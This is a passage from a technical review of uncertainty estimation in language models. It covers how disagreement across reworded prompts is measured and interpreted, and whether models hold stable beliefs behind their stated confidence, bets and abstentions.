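The five templates give probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.30. Their entropies are 0.199, 0.325, 0.423, 0.673 and 0.611 nats, which average 0.446. The average probability is 0.68, which gives a total entropy of 0.627 nats. The difference between the total and the average entropy, 0.181 nats or 29% of the total, is due to disagreement between the templates. If all five templates gave 0.68, the total would still be 0.627 nats, but none of it would be due to disagreement.

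The formula also separates the two cases that have the same average of 0.5 and the same Brier score. If ten wordings all give 0.5, the entire entropy of 0.693 is within prompts. If five give 0.99 and five give 0.01, only 0.056 is within prompts and the other 0.637 is disagreement between them.

### Error or ambiguity

In *Bayesian prompt ensembles*, Tonolini and colleagues connect the disagreement term to the model's mistakes. They imagine an ideal version of the model, trained on unlimited data, that gives the distribution $p^*$. They call prompts equivalent if this ideal model would answer all of them with the same $p^*$. In that case, with equal weights,

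$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \text{KL}(p_k\,\|\,p^*) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \text{KL}(p_k\,\|\,\bar p) + \text{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,p^*)$$

This follows from splitting $\log(p_k/p^*)$ into $\log(p_k/\bar p)$ and $\log(\bar p/p^*)$. The second logarithm is the same for every prompt, so averaging over the prompts turns the $p_k$ in front of it into $\bar p$. That term is then the divergence of $\bar p$ from $p^*$, which is never negative, so the disagreement can't exceed the prompts' average error. Tonolini and colleagues compare this to getting two different answers to prompts that should have the same one, in which case at least one must be wrong.

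The bound can be far below the actual error. In the running example, disagreement is 0.181 nats regardless of what probability the ideal model would give "yes". The prompts' average error is also 0.181 nats if the ideal model would give "yes" a probability of 0.68, but it is 0.548 if that probability is 0.95 and 1.607 if it is 0.05.

More importantly, the bound covers the error of the individual prompts and leaves out the error of their average, $\text{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,p^*)$. So the proof doesn't show that an averaged answer is more likely to be wrong when the prompts disagree. The proof also assumes that the prompts are equivalent, which the paper acknowledges nobody can verify without the ideal model.

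Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, use the same entropy formula but interpret disagreement as ambiguity in the question. For example, even a perfectly informed model can't answer "Who is the president of this country?", because the question doesn't name the country. They have a language model write clarifications, such as "This country refers to the US". The main model then answers the question with each clarification added, and its answers differ because the clarified questions differ.

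They tested this with GPT-3.5-turbo on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset with labels for ambiguous questions. Disagreement averaged 0.67 on ambiguous questions and 0.28 on clear ones. It detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.717 when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications and 0.898 when they came from the dataset. The entropy of repeated answers to the original question had an AUROC of only 0.549, little better than guessing, perhaps because the model tends to settle on one reading.

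Both interpretations can be right because they apply to different sets of prompts. Paraphrases should all have the same correct answer, so if the model's answers to them differ, at least one is wrong. Clarifications can have different correct answers, so even an ideal model would give different answers to them, and the proof in *Bayesian prompt ensembles* doesn't apply.

In practice, paraphrasing and clarifying get mixed up, since a paraphrase can settle an ambiguity by accident. For example, an AmbigQA question about the lowest number on the FM dial doesn't name a country, so a rewording that mentioned American radio would clarify it. One can separate the two effects by clarifying the question in several ways, rewording each clarified version, and applying the entropy formula twice.

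Suppose the question is "Do football players mostly use their hands?" The model gives "yes" probabilities of 0.90 and 0.70 under two wordings that specify American football, and 0.10 under each of two wordings that specify association football. The averaged answer has an entropy of 0.688 nats. Of this, 0.397 is the average entropy within a prompt, 0.016 comes from disagreement between wordings that specify the same sport, and 0.275 comes from disagreement between the two sports. Either kind of disagreement is a reason to distrust an answer to the original question. Here most of it is between the sports, so the user should name the sport. Disagreement between true paraphrases would instead be a reason to check the model's answer.

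### Agreement between prompts as a confidence score

The simplest way to turn disagreement into a confidence score is to compute the share of prompts that give the same answer. Portillo Wightman, Delucia and Dredze (2023) tested this in *Strength in Numbers* on ten multiple-choice datasets with three models, T0, FLAN-T5 and GPT-3. They used several prompts written by people and had a language model write more to get a finer scale. This confidence was better calibrated than the log-probability of the answer to a single prompt. But lower confidence overall could explain that improvement, so showing that disagreement predicts errors requires a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, such as AUROC.

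*SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where disagreement helps. GPT-3 answered "no" to "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" with a probability of 92%, although Jay-Z is about 17 years older. Repeating the same question would mostly produce "no" again. Of four paraphrases, two led to "yes" (83% and 94%) and two to "no" (97% and 95%). Assuming the remaining probability goes to the other answer each time, the average probability of "yes" across the five prompts is 0.39. Disagreement between the prompts then accounts for 0.408 of the 0.667 nats of total entropy. The averaged answer is still wrong, but its confidence is 0.61 instead of 0.92.

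SPUQ compares the answer to the original prompt with the answers to several altered prompts. Its confidence is the average similarity between the original answer and the others, usually with more weight on prompts closer to the original. Across five models from OpenAI and Google and four question-answering datasets, its ECE was about 50% lower on average than that of other methods, including repeated sampling from an unaltered prompt. Confidence also correlated better with accuracy as the number of altered prompts increased, up to about five.

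SPUQ changes the sampling temperature as well as the wording, so these gains don't come from rewording alone. Gao and colleagues chose the settings on 30 labelled questions and repeated this with five different sets. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, they chose a temperature above the usual 0.7 with every set, and they found that raising the temperature tends to lower ECE anyway. With one set, they chose meaningless additions, such as extra punctuation, instead of paraphrases. At the same temperature, the two had almost the same ECE, 0.103 and 0.102. At least in this case, disagreement between paraphrases seems to have been no more useful than disagreement caused by stray characters.

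Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) better isolate the effect of rewording in *Just rephrase it!*. They had three small open models answer ten rewordings of each multiple-choice question, and always took the model's most probable answer. Each prompt therefore gives one answer a probability of 1, so the entropy within prompts is zero and all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between prompts.

Their theory explains what such a vote share might measure. Let $m$ be the log-odds of the leading answer over its closest rival for an average wording, and suppose that each rewording shifts them by a random amount $\varepsilon$. The leading answer wins whenever $m + \varepsilon$ is above zero. If $\varepsilon$ has a logistic distribution with scale $s$, this happens with probability

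$$\Pr(\varepsilon > -m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/s}}$$

When $s$ is 1, the vote share equals the probability that the model gives the leading answer, so we can get that probability from the votes even if the vendor doesn't provide it. For any other $s$, the vote share equals the probability after temperature scaling with $T = s$. For example, if $m$ is 2, the vote share is 0.88 when $s$ is 1 and 0.73 when $s$ is 2.

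If $s$, the sensitivity to wording, is the same for every question, ranking yes/no answers by how much the prompts disagree gives the same order as ranking them by a single prompt's log-odds. Disagreement adds information about errors only if some questions are more sensitive to wording than others with the same log-odds.

Disagreement between reworded prompts seems to give information about which answers are wrong beyond what the model's own probabilities give. The rewording method that Yang and colleagues selected for comparison had a higher AUROC than those probabilities in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, it was 0.847 versus 0.741. But rewording also lowered accuracy from 74% to 60%, which can inflate AUROC.

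Suppose a model gets 74 of 100 questions right and its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.5. Rewording the prompts then turns 14 of the right answers into wrong ones, and the prompts disagree widely on those 14. If these new errors all rank below the 60 answers that are still right, AUROC rises to (14 × 1 + 26 × 0.5)/40 = 0.675, although the method still can't distinguish the original errors from right answers. For Mistral, even if all the new errors ranked perfectly, the original ones would need an AUROC of about 0.76 to produce the reported 0.847. The disagreement therefore did detect errors, but perhaps not much better than the model's own probabilities did.

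### Rewording compared with resampling

An alternative to measuring disagreement between prompts is to sample repeatedly from one prompt. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, drew 40 answers per question from a single prompt on nine reasoning datasets and used the agreement among the answers as the confidence. For LLaMA-70B, the Brier score was 0.154, compared with 0.252 for the model's token probabilities. For GPT-4, it was 0.119, compared with 0.154 for the better of two kinds of stated confidence. Three to five samples were enough for a noticeable improvement. So when a prompt ensemble beats the log-probability from one prompt, as in Portillo Wightman's experiments, resampling one prompt might have beaten it too.

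Lyu and colleagues also show that the measure of agreement matters. If ten answers split 5–4–1, the leading answer has half the votes and a lead of 0.1 over the runner-up. If the other five answers are all different, it still has half the votes, but its lead is 0.4. Using this lead instead of the vote share gave GPT-4 a slightly better Brier score (0.114), while most open models did better with the vote share. The same choice arises when the votes come from different prompts.

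Yang's team ran both kinds of ensemble on the same questions. The table shows their results averaged over three datasets and, for rewording, also over four instructions for rewriting the question. This version of the Brier score has a maximum of 2.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, one wording resampled | 75% | 0.644 | 0.467 |
| Mistral-7B, reworded | 60% | 0.864 | 0.498 |
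| Llama-2-7B, one wording resampled | 49% | 0.650 | 0.716 |
| Llama-2-7B, reworded | 41% | 0.728 | 0.765 |
| Llama-2-13B, one wording resampled | 48% | 0.779 | 0.638 |
| Llama-2-13B, reworded | 46% | 0.756 | 0.683 |

Rewording the prompt ranked answers much better for Mistral, somewhat better for the smaller Llama and slightly worse for the larger one. Choosing the best rewriting instruction for each dataset would raise the larger Llama's AUROC to 0.80, but that choice uses the test results. Combining rewording with random sampling, as SPUQ does, lowered the larger Llama's AUROC to 0.71.

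Resampling had the better Brier score for all three models, mainly because rewording reduced accuracy so much. The models wrote their own rewordings, some of which changed the question. In one example, the original question was which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the right option was saliva. Mistral wrote a longer version about which organ starts these changes "through enzyme secretion", which makes the two options that begin with "Enzymes" look more likely. Better paraphrases might have preserved more of the accuracy, but they might also have removed some of the apparent gain in AUROC.

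The difference between the models suggests when rewording is worth trying. Mistral's ECE under resampling was about as large as its error rate, so it must have given nearly the same answer every time. Ten samples of one prompt then add little to a single sample, and only a new wording produces any disagreement. The larger Llama's samples already varied a lot. (The smaller Llama fits less well, since its samples varied too and rewording still helped.)

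In Hou and colleagues' results, rewording also helped most where repeated answers varied least. In a separate test of whether uncertainty predicts wrong answers, they used rewordings instead of clarifications, with 200 questions per dataset. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the total entropy over several wordings had an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.638 for resampling one wording. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems that the model reasons through before answering, the scores were 0.897 and 0.882, a difference that could easily be chance. Resampled wrong answers varied less on the factual questions, with an average entropy of 0.56 nats, compared with 1.46 on the maths problems. The rewording method also seems to have used more runs, which makes its advantage harder to judge.

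The best comparison at equal compute is still *Mapping from Meaning*, where rewording improved calibration. But rewording isn't always the best method. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that need only a model's text output, on four models and four dataset settings, and found that none was consistently best. Methods that combine several signals did well under most conditions, which suggests using disagreement alongside other measures of confidence.

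These experiments show that answers with low agreement are wrong more often, which a user could also learn from the average probability. None of them compares questions that have the same average probability but different amounts of disagreement, so it is still unclear whether the disagreement term adds anything for a user who already has a well-calibrated average.

### When every wording leads to the same wrong answer

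Disagreement can't detect an error that occurs under every wording, and adding more paraphrases would only make the wrong answer look better supported. If all five templates give "yes" a probability of 0.95 and the ideal model would give it 0.05, the disagreement is zero but the error is 2.65 nats. All of that error is in $\text{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,p^*)$, the term missing from the bound.

*DISCOUQ* (Jiang, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on 2,750 questions from four benchmarks. (This is a different Jiang from the two cited earlier for paraphrased answers and CAPE.) The model answered each question under five role prompts, such as a devil's advocate and a systematic verifier, and reasoned before each answer. All five answers agreed on 41% of questions. The share of votes for the majority answer predicted whether that answer was right with an AUROC of 0.841 on MMLU, 0.798 on TruthfulQA, 0.796 on ARC-Challenge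 and only 0.647 on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning.

Jiang doesn't report how many unanimous answers were wrong on each benchmark, but his other results limit the possible numbers. On StrategyQA, all the prompts agreed on 47% of the 687 questions. But when he ranked the questions by votes, he could answer only 1.6% of them while keeping accuracy at 90% or more. If at least 90% of the unanimous answers had been right, he could have answered all the unanimous questions at that accuracy. So more than a tenth of the unanimous answers, over 32, must have been wrong. Sending every question with any disagreement to a human checker would have meant checking 53% of the questions, and more than a tenth of the remaining answers would still have been wrong.

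Unanimity was more reliable on TruthfulQA, even though its questions target common misconceptions. Jiang could have the model answer 57% of the 817 questions at 95% accuracy. These answers contained at most 23 errors and included all of the roughly 373 unanimous ones, so at most about 6% of the unanimous answers were wrong. One reason for the difference may be that StrategyQA's yes/no questions have only one wrong answer each, so prompts that get a question wrong must agree.

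For ARC-Challenge, Jiang mentions about 20 unanimous wrong answers, but this is probably the total number of wrong answers, since the model got 96% of the 500 questions right. A unanimous wrong answer can at best tie with a right answer in confidence, and the AUROC counts a tie as half. If a share $u$ of the errors is unanimous, the AUROC is at most $1 - u/2$. The AUROC was 0.796, so at most 41% of the errors were unanimous, or about eight of the 20.

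These figures may understate the problem for ordinary prompt ensembles. Jiang's role prompts encourage the model to reason in different ways, and one tells it to look for reasons the obvious answer might be wrong. Paraphrases of a single instruction would probably share more of their errors.

Unanimous answers all have the same vote share, so vote share has an AUROC of 0.5 among them, and finding the errors requires another signal. Jiang trained a logistic regression on labelled questions, using the vote share and the model's scores for the arguments on each side. The regression raised the average AUROC over all questions from 0.770 to 0.802, but reached only 0.59 among unanimous answers on StrategyQA.

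When Jiang gave two of the five roles to Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model than Qwen, the AUROC of the vote share rose from 0.798 to 0.881 on TruthfulQA but only from 0.647 to 0.675 on StrategyQA. The mixed group disagreed less often than five prompts to Qwen, but its disagreements better separated right answers from wrong ones.

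## Whether a stable belief lies behind the varying answers

Disagreement between prompts can be a useful warning whatever its cause, but it doesn't show whether the model has a stable degree of belief that its answer to each wording reflects with some error. If such a belief exists, answers to different wordings should cluster around a common value, and that value should also predict how the model bets on answers and when it chooses not to answer. Without one, the average should shift with the choice of wordings and predict little about those choices. The case for recalibrating a single prompt doesn't depend on such a belief, but it does assume that other prompts would add little information.

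A model that answers 90% of questions correctly under every wording must be drawing on something the wordings share, so we can reject the most extreme form of the sceptical view without an experiment. It is still unclear how much the answers vary with the wording, and on which questions.

### Consistency of answers

An early test gave a discouraging result. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, defined consistency as giving the same answer when only the wording changes. Their benchmark, ParaRel, has 328 English paraphrases for 38 relations, or about nine per relation. Each prompt is a sentence with a blank, so a model might have to complete both "Gadamer died in ..." and "Gadamer's place of death was ...". The consistency test uses only relations with one correct answer per subject, and the model has to choose from a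 fixed list of candidates (*The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, 2023). This keeps the test from counting "Erlangen" and "Erlangen, Germany" as different beliefs, which happened in Kamoda's experiments.

All the models that Elazar's team tested had poor consistency, though it varied a lot between relations. A model that names the same wrong city every time counts as consistent, so this result is evidence against stable beliefs, not just accurate ones. But the models were small by current standards and weren't trained to follow instructions.

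*How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) compared versions of RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, trained on between one million and 30 billion tokens of text. Versions trained on more text were both more accurate and more consistent. Some of the extra consistency may follow from the extra accuracy. If a model answers each of two wordings correctly with probability $a$, independently, it is right on both or wrong on both with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. This probability rises from 0.52 at 60% accuracy to 0.82 at 90%, even though the two answers are still independent.

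Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that researchers have also overestimated how much wording matters in newer models. (This is a different Hua from the one who averaged over rewordings of questions.) They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates each. When they took the option with the highest log-probability as the model's answer, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answer and a second language model judged whether it was correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

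Most prompt ensembles take their probabilities from the option labels. Under some templates the model may not begin its reply with a label, and those probabilities are then a poor guide to the answer it would give. Part of the variation between templates would then be measurement error, as supporters of averaging suppose. Besides averaging, one could let the model answer in its own words, but that would not provide a probability.

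Hua's team also had people check the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. For Gemma 2, the share was 86% on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Gemma's accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 90%, so if its errors under each template were independent, all 12 answers would be right on only 0.9¹², or 28%, of questions. The actual figure of 86% shows that whether an answer is right depends far more on the question than on the template, at least for easy questions.

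The same data show why stable accuracy is weak evidence of stable answers. Suppose correctness depends on the template for 140 of 1,000 questions, and the model has a 50% chance of answering each of those correctly under any template. Accuracy then has a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, about what Hua's team measured, because the changes mostly cancel. Twelve different wrong answers also count as agreement, so the 73% may overstate how stable the answers are. All the models used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so randomness can't explain the changes. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates hardly affect correctness, which is fair for comparing benchmark scores. But for a single GPQA question, there is an even chance that the template affects whether the answer is correct.

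*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (October 2026) repeated questions without rewording them, using questions on which neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a contradiction. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, while models fine-tuned on narrow tasks often took incompatible positions. Random variation is therefore an unlikely source of contradictions in frontier models on such questions. Resampling the same wording does not show how a model would answer under other wordings.

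### Confidence when the answer stays the same

A model's confidence can vary even when its answer doesn't. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked models to judge the same events repeatedly and checked the judgments against the rules of probability, such as P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B). The judgments often broke these rules and varied most when their average was in the middle of the scale.

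To explain this, Zhu and Griffiths draw on a theory that people estimate a probability by calling a few cases to mind. In its simplest form, a person counts the successes among $n$ imagined cases, and the resulting estimates have a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. With ten cases, that is 0.025 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.009 when it is 0.1. If this explanation is right, a stable $p$ lies behind the varying judgments, which is what supporters of averaging need. But any bounded scale tends to produce smaller variance near its ends, because judgments that average 0.02 have little room to vary.

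*Calibration Is Not Enough*, by Xia and colleagues, has the most detailed test of confidence under rewording. Their robustness score starts from the standard deviation of a question's confidence across $M$ prompts with the same meaning:

$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{SD}\bigl(c_{i1}, \ldots, c_{iM}\bigr)$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the confidence in the answer to question $i$ under prompt $j$. Numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the score runs from 0.5 to 1. Confidences drawn uniformly at random would score about 0.71, so a score of 0.93 is less impressive than it would be on a scale from 0 to 1.

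Two further scores, stability and sensitivity, compare the confidence given to different answers. Stability has the same form as robustness, but compares answers under one prompt that have the same meaning, such as "concave" and "concave lens". Sensitivity is the average difference in confidence between answers with different meanings, minus the average difference between answers with the same meaning. An estimator that always returns 0.5 has perfect robustness and stability but zero sensitivity.

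The paper first compared five methods on nine models, and a revised version covers ten methods. The questions came from four factual datasets, and the prompts used ten wordings of an instruction to give a short answer. The table shows results for seven of the methods on Natural Questions, averaged over the models.

| Source of the confidence | ECE | Robustness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
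| Token probabilities with Platt scaling | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is true | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Stated confidence | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Score from the model's attention | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| Separate model trained to predict correctness | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

The attention score had the best ECE of the seven, but it barely changed when the meaning of the answer changed. The methods that did respond to changes in meaning had much worse ECEs. Across all the results in the revised version, ECE and robustness were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.10, so good calibration doesn't show that a confidence will stay stable under rewording. Robustness and sensitivity had a correlation of −0.47, and methods seem to get a high robustness score partly by giving nearly the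 same number to everything.

If Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by 0.2, a rise in confidence from 0.50 to 0.95 becomes a rise from 0.50 to 0.64. The change shrinks equally whether the wording or the meaning of the answer caused it, so the robustness of a recalibrated prompt is not evidence that the model has a stable belief.

One of Xia's examples closely resembles the invented case of a model that is certain of opposite answers under different wordings. Asked to name the electrode where oxidation occurs, Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered "the anode" under all ten instructions. When asked whether that answer was true, it gave "True" a probability of 1.00 after five of the instructions and 0.00 after the other five, yet its stated confidence was 0.95 every time. Averaging would give 0.50 for the first measure and 0.95 for the second. A sceptic about stable beliefs can cite the first and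 a supporter can cite the second, and neither measure is obviously the right one. This case is extreme, however, as the average standard deviation of the "True" probability on Natural Questions was only 0.07.

Stated confidence looked stable partly because of which part of the prompt Xia's team reworded. Its average standard deviation over all the questions was 0.014 when they reworded the request for an answer. It was 0.087, six times as large, when they reworded the request for a confidence, for instance by asking for a "certainty" or for a phrase such as "highly likely".

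The robustness scores also leave out the worst instability, where rewording the prompt changed the answer itself. They measure changes in confidence only across prompts that led to the same answer as a default prompt. Those made up 88% of prompts on TriviaQA but 64% on PopQA.

Xia and colleagues leave out methods that estimate confidence from the consistency of several answers, because their own scores already require several answers per question. The paper therefore has no direct result for prompt ensembles, which would probably score well for reasons that have nothing to do with belief. Averages vary less than single prompts do, so even for the anode question, the standard deviation would fall from 0.5 to 0.11 for averages of 20 prompts drawn at random from a large pool, giving a robustness of 0.89. Averages of random draws from one person's list are bound to agree, so a test with wordings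 from two independent authors would be more informative. A vote share would also do well on the other two scores, because answers with the same meaning share their votes and the most common answer has more votes than the rarest by definition.

### Signals inside the model

A stable belief might be easier to find in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token, than in its answers. Researchers look for one by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether a statement is true. If a probe worked equally well however the statement was worded, the varying answers could be imperfect expressions of one internal state.

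The evidence so far is mostly negative. The classifier on activations in Xia's table is a probe of this kind, and it had the lowest robustness of all the methods on Natural Questions. Mistral-123B named the same element in answer to all ten wordings of one question, but the probe's confidence ranged from 0.00 to 0.98. In another example, the probe gave Llama 70B's answer "concave" a confidence of 1.00 and "concave lens" 0.07. Xia's team suggest this happens because the probe reads only the last token of the answer.

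*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studied models fine-tuned on wrong answers and found a direction in their activations that separated honest from dishonest responses almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.9997. On 106 paraphrased questions, the AUROC dropped to between 0.52 and 0.59 for every model, not far above chance. Swapping in synonyms lowered it as much as translating the question into another language and back, so the direction must have depended heavily on the exact wording. But ordinary models could behave differently, because narrow fine-tuning may make models incoherent, as *An Investigation of Model Coherence* warns.

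*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested two kinds of probe, and the probability of "True", on four families of models, using true and false statements that were increasingly unlike the training data. It concludes that the models' representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance to that data. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that such representations also depend on context, and cites other work in which a probe's output correlated with sentence length and word frequency. A probe might also detect what people commonly believe instead of what the model treats as true.

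These failures are stronger evidence that particular probes are flawed than that the model lacks stable beliefs. A probe trained on one wording may rely on features of that wording, even if the activations also contain a signal that all wordings share. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) similarly warns that a probe trained and tested on similar datasets may learn features specific to them. To find a shared signal, researchers could train probes on many paraphrases of each statement and test them on new ones. If those probes still failed, the case for the sceptical view would be much stronger.

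### Bets and abstentions

A belief should also guide choices. According to Smolin and Wilder's summary, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes two conditions for calling a number the belief behind an agent's choices. The number must contain all the relevant information the agent uses, and a higher number must make the matching action more likely.

Smolin and Wilder have the best evidence that some models come close to this. Besides the kidney-disease patients, they used games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who has a hidden role, and forecasts of social-science experiments. For each of 500 cases per domain, each model answered three questions about probability and made 13 decisions. The decisions included bets, such as one that wins two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't. That bet is worth taking if the event's probability $p$ satisfies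 $2p > 1 - p$, which means $p > 1/3$.

For the most capable models, a degree of belief inferred from either kind of answer correctly predicted which of two cases would rank higher on the other kind 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions remained accurate even for types of decision, such as bets, that were left out of the fitting. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one brought no detectable improvement. These results favour a single degree of belief behind both kinds of answer that also governs behaviour, at least in capable models.

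Finding that value may not take many prompts. With the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. This supports using one prompt and then correcting only for calibration. Weaker models' stated probabilities summarized their beliefs less well, so combining prompts could help more with them, but their answers also had less in common.

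The model's beliefs about any one patient may be less stable than the rankings suggest. A patient with many risk factors should get a high probability and a recommendation for testing under every prompt, and a simple formula that counted risk factors would also look coherent across patients. Smolin and Wilder also varied the kind of output they asked for instead of rewording one question. A model could rank patients well under every wording and still give the same patient 0.6 under one paraphrase and 0.8 under another.

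Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied abstention. They first had GPT-4o answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and corrected its confidence with a temperature of 4.1, fitted on other questions. A second prompt added a fifth option for cases with no clearly correct answer, and GPT-4o chose that option 56.6% of the time. An increase of 0.1 in its confidence under the first prompt lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. So the confidence from one prompt predicted a choice under another, as it should if both reflect a common state. The match was far from perfect, since the leading answer changed between the two prompts on 18% of questions.

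Kumaran and colleagues also changed Gemma 3 27B's activations directly. They computed the average difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model answered. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This is better evidence of causation than a correlation. However, they defined high confidence as a large gap between the best answer and the option to abstain, so the difference they added or subtracted probably reflected some tendency to abstain as well as confidence.

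A model with stable confidence might still behave inconsistently. In another test, Kumaran's team told models to abstain unless their confidence exceeded a threshold. Gemma mostly ignored the instruction that had worked for GPT-4o, so the team tried 20 paraphrases. With the threshold at 100%, a model that followed the instruction would almost always abstain. Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions with 13 of the paraphrases, but not with the other seven. The wording therefore affected how Gemma used its confidence, whether or not it also changed the confidence itself.

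The link between belief and action looks weaker when a model acts over many steps. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked models moving through simple maps described in text. The models reported less uncertainty as they approached a decision, but individual changes in belief didn't consistently explain changes in their preferred action. This is some evidence against the idea that a belief governs behaviour, although the researchers acknowledge that their measurements can't identify the cause of each failure.

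These experiments did not test whether an averaged confidence predicts choices better than a single one. Kumaran's team came closest. They ran GPT-4o on each question 20 times with the options shuffled, but they used those runs to calculate the share of correct answers, which predicted abstention much less well than confidence under one order did. This makes sense because a model that is confidently wrong in every order would be expected to answer rather than abstain. Averaging the confidence over the 20 orders would directly test the idea behind prompt ensembles. If there is a stable belief and the orders only add noise, the average should predict abstention better than the confidence from any single order.
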